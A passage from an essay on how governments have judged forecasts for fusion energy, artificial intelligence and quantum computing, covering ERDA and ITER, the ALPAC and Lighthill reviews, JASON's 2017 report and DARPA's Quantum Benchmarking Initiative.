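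The final act, *Public Law 96-386* (U.S. Congress, 1980), relaxed the timetable a little. It called for an engineering device by 1990 and made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, cited highly encouraging experiments and "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled fusion. That confidence was about the physics, not the engineering for which the act set a date.

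The act left Congress to vote the money each year. President Carter lost the election a month after signing it, oil prices later fell, and the Reagan administration preferred to leave demonstration plants to industry. The Department of Energy (1985) described fusion as "a future energy option" and fitted its plan to national priorities for basic and applied research. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore and closed it without running any experiments. The goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century is still in the U.S. Code (2024).

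In 1995 a panel of PCAST, the president's science council, reviewed what was left of the fusion programme. Its chairman, John Holdren, had trained in plasma physics. The Department of Energy was aiming for a demonstration plant by about 2025, which the panel calculated would take an average of $645 million a year over the next decade. The programme was getting about $370 million. The panel gave up the 2025 target and worked out what was worth doing with about $320 million a year, instead of asking for the larger sum. Congress provided even less for 1996, about $244 million, but the panel had given officials a plan they could realistically adopt.

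### Was it only the money?

Fusion researchers often argue, with good reason, that the forecasts of the 1970s did not fail, because nobody funded the programmes they assumed. People who quote only the 1998 date leave out ERDA's warning that fusion might never arrive under a programme of steady research, which is close to what the government funded.

We can still test the forecasts against the machines that governments did fund. The most important American one was the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, the next large step in ERDA's plan. Its designers hoped it would roughly break even. It started up in 1982 and peaked at 10.7 megawatts of fusion power in 1994, a little over a quarter of the power heating the plasma. Europe's equivalent, JET, reached 16 megawatts in 1997, about two thirds of its heating power. The plasma lost heat faster than the designers had expected, especially at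 higher heating power, and a larger budget could not have changed that.

More money might have shortened the delay. The Princeton machine did not use tritium until late 1993, partly because of tight budgets, and a better-funded programme could have tried other designs at the same time. But the United States was never the only country funding fusion research. ERDA estimated that the American programme made up about a third of the world effort, and neither Europe nor Japan has built a demonstration plant.

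ERDA also seems to have underestimated the cost. Its $15 billion was supposed to cover several large machines and the demonstration reactor. ITER, a single experiment that will never generate electricity, is already a project of more than €20 billion, partly because of its unusual organisation. A fully funded American programme would probably have got much further than the real one but still missed the 1998 date.

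Nobody can prove a forecast that depends on a budget wrong unless the government pays for the whole program. ERDA could have tied each early instalment of funding to a result, such as a plasma of a stated temperature, density and duration by 1983. Congress would then have learned within a few years whether the planners understood the problem, and if they were right, they would have had a stronger claim to the rest of the money.

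### ITER

ITER grew out of a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. Its members are now the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. They are building a large tokamak in southern France, designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for several minutes.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium and tritium | Approximate cost |
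|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About 2021 | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25 billion |

The cost figures are rough because members mostly contribute parts instead of cash and price them differently. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, a figure ITER's managers rejected. The nine-year slip in first operation between the last two plans overstates the delay, because the 2016 plan called for a brief test of an incomplete machine in 2025, while the 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete one. The date for using the real fuel slipped by four years.

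Physics has so far caused little of ITER's delay. Each member wanted its own companies to learn how to make the difficult parts, so factories on three continents built pieces that had to fit together to within millimetres. The director in France could not order the national agencies that paid those factories to do anything. In 2022 engineers found that parts of the vacuum vessel did not fit together well enough to be welded and that cooling pipes had cracked.

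ITER's rules require an outside review of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 review. His team recommended replacing the director-general sooner than planned, cutting the number of senior managers and drawing up a realistic schedule. ITER's members tried to keep the report confidential, but The New Yorker published its main findings in early 2014. Bernard Bigot became director-general in 2015, and ITER produced its first realistic schedule a year later.

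The review was blunt and had an effect, but it came seven years after the members signed the agreement. They had also promised not to withdraw for the first ten years. That promise protected ITER from the changes of mind that had damaged the American programme, but it also made the project hard to stop over bad news about cost.

### The National Ignition Facility

The US government built the National Ignition Facility at Livermore mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. The facility fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that crush a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. Livermore had expected the building and its lasers to cost a little over $1 billion, but they cost about $3.5 billion and were ready in 2009.

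The project's goal was ignition, which it defined as getting more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered. Livermore's computer simulations predicted success, and its managers planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. The JASON group of scientists had reviewed the plans in 2005 and concluded that success in the first attempts, then due in 2010, was possible but unlikely.

JASON was right. By the deadline, the best shots had produced less than 1% as much energy as the laser light contained. The capsules did not collapse evenly, and material from their shells mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The simulations had underestimated both problems. In 2016, government reviewers were still unsure whether the facility would ever reach ignition with its existing equipment.

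On 5 December 2022, a fusion experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released 3.15 megajoules from fuel that had been hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. Livermore's scientists had spent the previous decade making smoother capsules, changing the shape of the laser pulse and correcting their models against experiments. In April 2025, a shot released 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1 megajoules of laser energy.

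Livermore's managers correctly predicted that the machine could achieve ignition, but it took ten years longer than they expected. Critics who took the 2012 failure as proof that it would never work made the same kind of mistake as the panel that gave up on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. JASON had doubted only that the first attempts would succeed, which was as much as the evidence supported. The facility survived because the weapons programme had other uses for it. If it had been only an energy project, Congress might well have closed it in 2012.

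A fusion power station is still a long way off. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, which released about 1% of that as fusion energy. The 2025 shot returned only about 3%. The facility was not designed to be efficient, and newer lasers waste much less energy. But a power station would also have to fire several times a second, using capsules that cost far less than Livermore's.

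### Paying companies for results

Since about 2020 private investors have put billions of dollars into fusion companies, many of which promise power in the 2030s or earlier. Officials therefore have to judge claims from firms that need good news to raise money. In May 2023 the US Department of Energy chose eight companies for a programme modelled on the one NASA used to develop private cargo ships for the International Space Station. The department and each company agree on a list of technical milestones and a price for each. The company does the work with its own money, and the department pays only after outside experts confirm that the company has met the milestone.

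Unlike the 1976 plan, this approach commits money in stages, and the government loses very little if a company fails. In September 2025, for example, the department confirmed that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, had completed a test of its magnets, and paid it $8 million.

But the programme started with only $46 million for all eight companies, while Commonwealth alone had raised almost $3 billion by 2025. A company with that much private money can miss a government milestone and carry on. Many of the early milestones were designs and development plans, which show that a company has thought about the hard parts but not that it can build them. The checks are more useful for gathering information than for controlling the companies, and they would be more useful if the department published the milestones and whether each company met them.

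The companies' own dates have slipped too, though by less than ITER's. Commonwealth planned to run its test tokamak, SPARC, in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it had installed the first of SPARC's eighteen main magnets and expected to switch the machine on in 2027. If SPARC works, it should pass scientific break-even by a wide margin, but it will not generate electricity. Helion, a company in Washington state, had said its Polaris machine would generate net electricity in 2024. In February 2026 it announced that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. That is real progress on the physics, but it is not net electricity. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with power from 2028.

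The government has meanwhile lost the standing body best placed to assess such claims. For decades, the Fusion Energy Sciences Advisory Committee, made up of outside researchers, advised the department on what to fund. Many members worked in fusion and wanted the field to grow, so the committee was never fully independent, but they could distinguish technical results from publicity. In the autumn of 2025, amid wider cuts to advisory committees, the department replaced it and five others with a single committee for all the sciences it supports. A few weeks later, the department published a plan to help companies put fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. Unlike the 1976 plan, it did not specify how much funding was needed to meet that date.

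## Government panels on artificial intelligence, 1966 to 2017

American and British officials began commissioning assessments of artificial intelligence in the 1960s. Nobody could measure how far a program was from human intelligence in the way that fusion researchers could measure how far a plasma was from break-even, so the panels mostly had to compare programs with people, and results with earlier promises.

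### Machine translation and ALPAC

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty chosen Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded research for a decade. In 1963 they asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

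John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that two members had worked on machine translation and given up, disillusioned. The others included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. No member was likely to lose a grant by judging machine translation harshly, though people who have left a field may be biased towards thinking they were right to leave.

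ALPAC decided that the agencies had mainly wanted cheaper or better translation, so it studied Russian translation as a whole and reported the results in *Language and Machines* (1966). The air force ran a machine translation system whose output human editors corrected, at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The air force system took 109 days to deliver an average document. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. English translations usually run longer than the Russian, but not by enough to account for the difference in price.

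The committee also cited a test in which people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and took 21% longer. Those who read machine translations corrected by an editor still scored 13% lower.

The committee also found no shortage of translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone wanted to mechanise so small an industry. The committee calculated that the agencies had spent some $20 million on research in ten years, though Hutchins thinks the true figure was nearer $12 million or $13 million. A free and perfect machine could have repaid either sum within two years, so the industry's small size was a weaker argument for stopping than it looks. The case for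 stopping depended on the technical judgement that no such machine was close.

The committee defined machine translation as translation without human help, and wrote that for general scientific text "none is in immediate prospect". It was more cautious about the distant future, and printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge. The committee wanted the government to keep funding the study of language by computer as a science. Pierce later suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, because officials at the Academy feared that agencies would read the report and cut all funding.

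Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and left the public believing that it was hopeless. Nelson (1967) found only a few American projects left and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". ALPAC did not cause all of this decline, since Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963.

Useful systems arrived sooner than most readers of the report would have expected. The US Air Force installed one called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976 (Hutchins, 2014). The output was rough but still useful to the Commission, which had far more to translate than American physicists did. ALPAC had considered only American needs. It had also dismissed evidence of unmet demand by remarking that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". The remark fairly describes what happened once translation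 became free and people began translating web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a human to translate. Good general translation came from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, in this case huge collections of translated text. Google adopted them in late 2016, fifty years after the report.

### Lighthill's survey

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, approached Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, about surveying AI. Researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and the Council wanted an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the survey. The Council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

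Lighthill had nothing to gain from any particular answer, but the Council may have had one in mind. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses archival records to show that the Council gave the supposedly independent survey a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and links it to worries about cost. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so he might have reached the same conclusion unprompted.

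Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He thought two of them, automation for particular jobs and computer models of the nervous system, were respectable, if disappointing. The third part, work on robots and general problem-solving programs, was supposed to join the other two into a single subject, and he thought it was failing.

His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of the problem. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line five moves ahead for each side must check 35 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 million billion, positions. At a million positions a second, that takes about 87 years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could look only about one move further ahead for each side.

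Programs avoided the combinatorial explosion by using rules of thumb to decide what to ignore, and Lighthill observed that people had to supply those rules from their own knowledge of the subject. The best chess programs played at the level of county club players, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written in the criteria for a good position. A program for general use would need such knowledge of every subject it handled.

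John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field, answered in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had spent years finding ways to reduce it. One method, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. At best it cuts the search above to about 100 million positions, which would take under two minutes. But it comes close to that only if the program looks at good moves first, which again requires some knowledge of chess.

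McCarthy's larger complaint was that Lighthill's scheme left out the main subject of AI, how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a brain or a machine. He also conceded that too many papers merely reported that a computer had done something new, that some colleagues had published predictions that failed, and that the field had been "only moderately successful".

Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group and wanted the American computer, attacked Lighthill's methods. He wrote that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He compared robots to the wind tunnels in which engineers test theories of flight, and thought it absurd to judge such equipment as if it were the purpose of the research. His point about robots was good, but his objection to the three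 categories was less convincing because, as Agar found, Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the Council in the 1960s.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but British academics and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. He later claimed his report had helped the work at Edinburgh flourish.

He was right in his main forecast, that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on fast search and human chess knowledge, much as he had described. But he had also written that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s banks had machines that read handwritten cheques, and people could dictate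 letters to a home computer. Both relied on programs that had learned from large numbers of examples. In December 2017 the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human advice beyond the rules, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers within ten years. These machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The planners wanted them to perform at least 100 million logical steps a second, about a thousand times what the best existing systems could do. They also wanted the computers to converse, and to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

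A committee of Japanese academics, government researchers and company engineers began preparing the plan in 1979. The study was in-house, since many of the committee's members worked for organisations that would take part. The ministry presented the plan to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, more to announce it than to have them check it.

Other governments reacted within months. Britain appointed a committee drawn mostly from industry and government, led by John Alvey of British Telecom. In 1983 the government approved a five-year programme of about £350 million, with industry paying £150 million. The research council that had lost confidence in AI after Lighthill's survey held a new review in September 1982 and accepted its findings, which became the part of the programme called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words "artificial intelligence".

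In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found AI companies, co-wrote a book warning that Japan might take over the computer industry. That October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, with about $600 million planned for the first five years. The agency's own staff wrote the plan, in which they promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

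Each of these governments treated another country's plan as a reason to hurry, but the Japanese targets showed only what Japan hoped to do. British physicists had checked the Soviet fusion results by measuring the plasma themselves, but in Tokyo in 1981 there was no machine to test. A visitor could still have asked for experimental evidence that faster logic would let a machine converse or translate. The planners had none, only a promising programming language and a theory.

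Japan spent about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million. The institute built parallel computers that nearly reached the low end of its speed target and gave its software away, but it never produced the machines that were meant to converse and translate. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that the special hardware had little advantage. The British programme trained researchers and got companies and universities to work together, but produced few successful products. DARPA's vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly in good conditions, and the agency dropped it. The DARPA programme's best result was software for planning military transport, which the armed forces used during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later said that this software alone had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI, but that claim served the agency's interests and is hard to check.

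### JASON separates AI from AGI

By 2016 neural networks were beating older methods at recognising images and speech, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON what it should invest in. JASON's January 2017 report described the successes of these networks since 2010 as "broad and unforeseen", according to Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017).

In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, JASON distinguished AI, which is aimed at specific tasks, from AGI, a research area that tries to build machines able to "perform any task that a human might do". JASON noted that AGI had few researchers and little funding, and thought it was more visible to futurists, science fiction writers and the public than its size or success deserved. Because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area", JASON advised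 the Pentagon to keep its investment there "modest" and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs.

JASON applied the same distinction to weapons. Many could already act without an operator, but JASON argued that they were following complicated rules and were "not even a small step" towards machines that choose their own goals. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes JASON's view that human-like AI was "at most a small part" of what mattered to the Pentagon about AI, and reports that the group called fears of an existential threat at best "uninformed".

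Three months earlier, the White House had made a more specific forecast. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) opens with a letter stating that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly within twenty years. John Holdren, who had led the 1995 review of fusion, was one of the letter's two signers. The forecast runs until 2036. JASON's advice is harder to judge because it had no date.

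JASON had judged the prospects of general AI largely by the small group of people who said they were working on it. Its distinction between general AI and AI for specific tasks obscured where later progress would come from. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Companies trained these models to predict the next word of a text, which looks like a specific task, and found that the same model could then translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

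In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, which is enough for a gold medal. In September, a version of Google's model solved ten of the twelve problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, also at gold-medal level. Neither result meets JASON's definition of AGI, which covers every task a human might do, including physical ones. But both are hard to reconcile with the view that progress on specific tasks does not improve general ability.

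Some of JASON's advice holds up well. It told the Pentagon to track the fastest-moving parts of AI, including neural networks, and to employ people who understood them. It also warned that these networks were "almost unknowably intricate" and could fail in unexpected ways. It said engineers had no established way to verify them, which is still largely true. Its technical forecast was more questionable. *Research on AI for DoD*, a summary posted online, says that neural networks were "not the only or final answer" and would more likely become one part of hybrid systems. Today's models do use search engines and other software, but most of their capability comes from the network.

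### Forecasts for a method and for a field

All three panels described existing methods fairly accurately. The rules and dictionaries of the 1960s never produced good general translation, and hand-written knowledge never produced a general problem-solver. The panels were much worse at imagining what might replace those methods, and readers of their reports tended to take a judgment that existing methods would fail as a judgment that any method would. ALPAC's readers did this despite Yngve's letter. Lighthill encouraged this reading by treating the combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to general intelligence of any kind, although his evidence came from programs with hand-written rules.

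Enthusiasts' predictions in the same years were usually less accurate. In 1972, respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve enough by 1978.

| Subject | Enthusiasts | Panel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Dostert, 1954: important fields in three to five years | ALPAC, 1966: no immediate prospect | Rough systems in use from 1970, good general ones from about 2016 |
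| Chess | McCarthy's bet: much stronger programs by 1978 | Lighthill, 1972: club standard, no date for mastery | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| General intelligence | Lighthill's correspondents, 1972: possible in the 1980s | Lighthill, 1972: not in the twentieth century | Not in the twentieth century |

An official planning five or ten years ahead would therefore have done better to believe the panels, at least until 2017. The Fifth Generation shows the harm that believing the enthusiasts could do. Believing the panels also did harm, although it is harder to measure. In his reply to Lighthill, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland warned that Britain already had too few trained AI researchers, and a decade of low confidence in the field cannot have eased that shortage. The low confidence probably did not delay the whole field by much, because research continued in the United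 States, and neural networks also needed fast computers and vast amounts of digital text, which came mostly from other industries.

A panel can hardly be expected to predict an invention, but it can name the obstacle it sees and the result that would show someone had overcome it, so that its sponsor knows when to ask again. For Lighthill, that result might have been a program that learned to recognise a few thousand spoken words from examples. His survey contains no such test, and the Council did not seriously return to the subject for ten years. JASON knew that neural networks had just surprised the experts, which gave it another reason for caution. After such a surprise, experts should allow for a wider range of dates, but JASON assumed that general AI would advance slowly because it had done so until then.

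## Quantum computing: a government programme that tests companies' claims

The panels on artificial intelligence judged the field from outside, mostly by its published results. Since 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has instead paid quantum computing companies to hand over their designs, and a team of government-funded experts checks whether anyone could build them.

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1, while a quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in a combination of both. This should make it enormously faster for a few kinds of problem. Its most likely uses are simulating molecules and materials, and breaking much of the encryption that protects the internet. But qubits are fragile, so operations on them sometimes go wrong. If one operation in a thousand fails, a calculation of a billion operations will contain about a million errors. Most designers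 therefore want a fault-tolerant machine, which spreads information over many qubits so that it can correct errors as it runs.

Outsiders can hardly judge the dates that companies publish for such machines. Engineers make qubits from trapped ions, superconducting circuits, silicon, single atoms or light, and an expert on one kind may know little about the obstacles facing another. The most important measurements are often trade secrets. The dates can also refer to different kinds of machine. Quantinuum (2025), a Colorado company, plans to launch a fault-tolerant computer called Apollo in 2029, but the design it gave DARPA was for a separate, utility-scale machine called Lumos. Someone who read only "fault-tolerant by 2029" could easily mistake 2029 for the date of the utility-scale machine.

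### The pilot programme

In 2022 DARPA invited proposals for revolutionary ways to build a useful quantum computer within ten years. It wanted to reduce the danger of "strategic surprise" from approaches that most experts were ignoring (DARPA, 2023). In January 2023 it chose three companies. Atom Computing holds arrays of atoms in place with light, PsiQuantum sends light through silicon chips, and Microsoft is trying to make qubits from an exotic state of matter.

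That December, DARPA moved Microsoft and PsiQuantum to the next phase. Its announcement, *Utility-Scale Quantum Program Advances Toward Prototyping* (2023), does not mention Atom Computing. By February 2025 more than 50 experts had examined the two companies' plans, and DARPA (2025) selected both for the final phase. Stoutimore, the official who now runs the programme, writes in a set of slides, *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2025), that according to conventional wisdom neither company had "a serious chance of success". Neither has built a useful machine, so that view may still be right. But a panel that relied on it would probably have dropped both companies before looking at their data.

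### Value and cost

In July 2024 DARPA expanded the pilot into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to assess whether any company's approach can produce, by 2033, a computer whose computational value exceeds its cost.

DARPA generally measures value in dollars. According to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024), the cost includes building and running the machine but not the research behind it. A computer that costs $400 million to build and $60 million a year to run for ten years would pass if it did more than $1 billion worth of computing, even if the company had spent $3 billion developing it. A machine could meet DARPA's definition and still lose its maker money.

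The value is much harder to estimate, and DARPA expects each company to propose its own method. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that for most suggested uses, nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best ordinary alternative. An earlier DARPA programme estimated how large a quantum computer would need to be for tasks such as developing rocket fuels and corrosion-resistant materials. Stoutimore's fairly cautious summary is that large quantum computers "could be industrially useful". Better software for ordinary computers could also reduce a quantum computer's value, even if its builders make no mistakes.

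The 2033 deadline gives companies a reason to exaggerate. One questioner asked DARPA whether a company that honestly expected to succeed in 2036 should claim 2033, give the true date or not apply. DARPA recommended that the company describe what it would build by 2036, what it would have achieved by 2033 and how it might go faster. The reply was sensible, but it left open whether a company that gave 2036 as its date could be accepted.

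### Three stages

| Stage | What the company must provide | Expected length | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible concept for a useful computer | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | A research plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Components and prototypes for the government team to test | About 36 months, varying by company | $300 million |

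These terms come from DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), its latest call for entrants. A company first sends a short written proposal. If DARPA is interested, the company gives a one-hour presentation and then answers questions for two hours.

In Stage A the company receives up to $150,000 for an opening meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for a final report. The testers explain the design back to the company as they understand it, which should expose any part the company has explained badly or not worked out. They grade about 50 items on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds", according to Stoutimore. The items include how the parts connect, how the machine corrects errors, and whether the company has analysed its costs and suppliers. Meanwhile, physicists examine selected problems in depth, and a third group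 estimates what the computer would be worth.

Stage B covers the work between the concept and the finished design. DARPA pays up to $5 million for tasks common to all companies and up to $10 million for preparing the tests in Stage C. The payment for preparing tests cannot exceed a third of the company's annual spending on developing its computer. In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year cannot exceed half of that spending, so each company must persuade someone else to pay the rest.

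Stage C ends when DARPA and the company agree that the main risks are low enough to finish the design and begin manufacture. The company does not have to build the full computer. A company that passes in 2029 will have a well-supported forecast that it can build the computer, and will then have four years to do so.

DARPA has been less specific about what counts as a pass. It publishes what it grades companies on but not the grades they need, and it invites companies to the next stage at its own discretion. Stage A pays companies for meetings and reports, so the test is whether DARPA then offers them another contract. A strict staged commitment would have named the required results in advance. That would be difficult for such different technologies, but without published thresholds outsiders cannot tell whether DARPA has applied the same standard to every company.

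### How the testers get the data

A company will not show its trade secrets to people who might work for a rival. DARPA allows only its own staff, its support contractors and the test team to see the data a company provides for checking its design. They may not pass the data to anyone else without the company's written permission, and nobody may use it for manufacturing.

DARPA also bars organisations from being both testers and entrants, and adjusts the testing team for each company to avoid conflicts of interest. In the pilot, the testers came from government laboratories and federally funded research centres. By July 2025, Stoutimore counted more than 293 experts from 11 organisations besides DARPA, equivalent to 137.5 full-time staff. Few outside reviewers of the earlier megaprojects had anything like these resources.

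These rules make the testers independent of any one company, but not of the quantum computing field. Someone who has spent a career on quantum computing may want it to succeed, much as members of the old fusion advisory committee wanted fusion to grow. Some of DARPA's partners also have an interest in a good result. Illinois, which is developing a quantum site, may contribute up to $140 million over five years to work that supports the programme, with DARPA matching its contribution.

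*Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of $150 million while DARPA is still testing the company's technology. If the loan goes ahead, an unfavourable test result could cost the department money. The testers may still report honestly, but their superiors will have a reason to hope for a favourable result.

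### Who has advanced

In April 2025 DARPA (2025) announced that it had chosen 18 companies for Stage A, and it had named 16 of them by the end of the month. Eleven of those 16 were in Stage B by November, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). Google joined Stage A in September 2025, and the French company Quandela joined in May 2026.

On 7 October 2026 DARPA moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and the Australian company Diraq into Stage C, where Microsoft and PsiQuantum already were. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Stoutimore as saying that in this stage "we begin moving from plans to proof". Seven companies were in Stage B and two in Stage A. DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organisations in all.

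DARPA now estimates on its programme page that at least one company will more likely than not create an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It argues that the companies face different obstacles, so one company's failure need not affect the others. If each of the 15 companies on DARPA's current list had a 5% chance of success, and their chances were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would succeed.

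However, as with the four methods of making bomb material in 1942, the chances are not fully independent. Every company needs customers with problems that a quantum computer can solve more cheaply than an ordinary one. If there were an even chance that no such problem was valuable enough, the 54% would fall to 27%. DARPA may have good reasons to be more optimistic, since its testers have seen data that nobody else has. But it has not published the calculation, and it acknowledges in its 2026 call for entrants that many scientists and engineers think a useful machine of conventional design is decades away.

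### What happens to the failures

DARPA names the companies it funds, but it never names the applicants it rejects or announces that a company has failed a stage. Five of the 16 companies named in April 2025 were missing from both the November 2025 Stage B list and the October 2026 list: Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. They may not all have failed. DARPA's list leaves out companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for the next contract. In 2025, IonQ bought Oxford Ionics and Google bought Atlantic Quantum.

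Atom Computing's record is just as hard to interpret. DARPA left it out of the pilot's second phase without giving a reason, admitted it to the larger programme in 2025 and promoted it to the final stage in 2026. DARPA deserves credit for letting the company recover from an early setback, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company had solved a problem or the testers had been wrong the first time.

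Good news is much easier to find than bad news, because companies can generally release their own data, while the testers need permission from both DARPA and the company before disclosing the company's secrets. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's chief executive called reaching Stage C "a significant vote of confidence". IBM's head of research said that reaching it validated the strength of the company's path. Yet in the same announcement, IBM (2026) described Stage C as the phase in which independent experts test hardware to determine whether a company can build a fault-tolerant computer, so both companies had been admitted to the main test but had not yet passed it.

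This secrecy is defensible because companies volunteer for the programme, and fewer would do so if a bad grade could scare off their investors. Government officials can still benefit, because DARPA promises to share its results with other agencies. But the public sees only which companies move forward, so the field may look healthier than it is. DARPA could partly correct this without naming companies by publishing how many concepts fell short and on which of the 50 items.

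### Strengths and limits of the design

DARPA judges every company against the same definition of success. Like the planners of the atomic bomb in 1942, it can keep several methods going, but its judges do not run any of the competing projects. It also does not have to rank the methods before it has the evidence.

The company also has to prove its case. When someone asked why DARPA was unconvinced by a particular kind of qubit, DARPA replied that the programme was open to all technologies and asked the company to "please convince DARPA". In Stage B, DARPA asks the company for a research plan, as the Pentagon asked the Fletcher panel for one on missile defence, but the company's own staff do not decide whether the plan is good enough.

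Like the fusion programme that pays companies by milestone, DARPA's programme pays more as the evidence builds, but the sums are much larger. Stage A covered 18 concepts, and DARPA paid the companies at most $18 million in total. If all six companies now in Stage C received the maximum, DARPA would pay them $1.8 billion and would also have to cover the cost of the testers. It is not obliged to spend that much. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and anything beyond the first instalment depends on later funding decisions, as Edwards reports. The government can therefore stop without abandoning a half-built machine, although stopping would become harder if the Pentagon also lent the companies money.

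DARPA can test only the companies that apply, which is the programme's most serious limit. Several foreign companies have entered, but no Chinese company is on the list. DARPA therefore learns little directly about China, the rival most likely to cause the kind of strategic surprise the programme is meant to prevent. American planners in 1942 similarly knew little about the German bomb programme.

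Quantum computing also suits this kind of test unusually well. For a given task, such as breaking a particular code, specialists can estimate how many qubits and operations a computer needs and work out how reliable each component must be. No comparable calculation exists for AGI. Quantum companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because they need money for years before they can sell a useful machine, and a government endorsement helps them raise it. A company with plenty of customers and private funding could decline to show the government its plans.

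## How governments now get advice on AGI

The companies trying to build AGI depend much less on government money than quantum computing companies do, and they will carry on whether or not a government approves. Today's leaders therefore have to decide how to respond to projects already under way, whereas Roosevelt and Kennedy had to decide whether to start one.

Those decisions still depend on what AI will be able to do, and when. Governments choose how much research to fund, what rules to set, which countries may buy advanced chips, what their armed forces should plan for and whether to negotiate treaties. An official writing a safety rule mainly needs to know what this year's models can do. Someone approving power stations that take ten years to build needs a forecast, and a treaty negotiator needs to know how advanced the other side's AI is.

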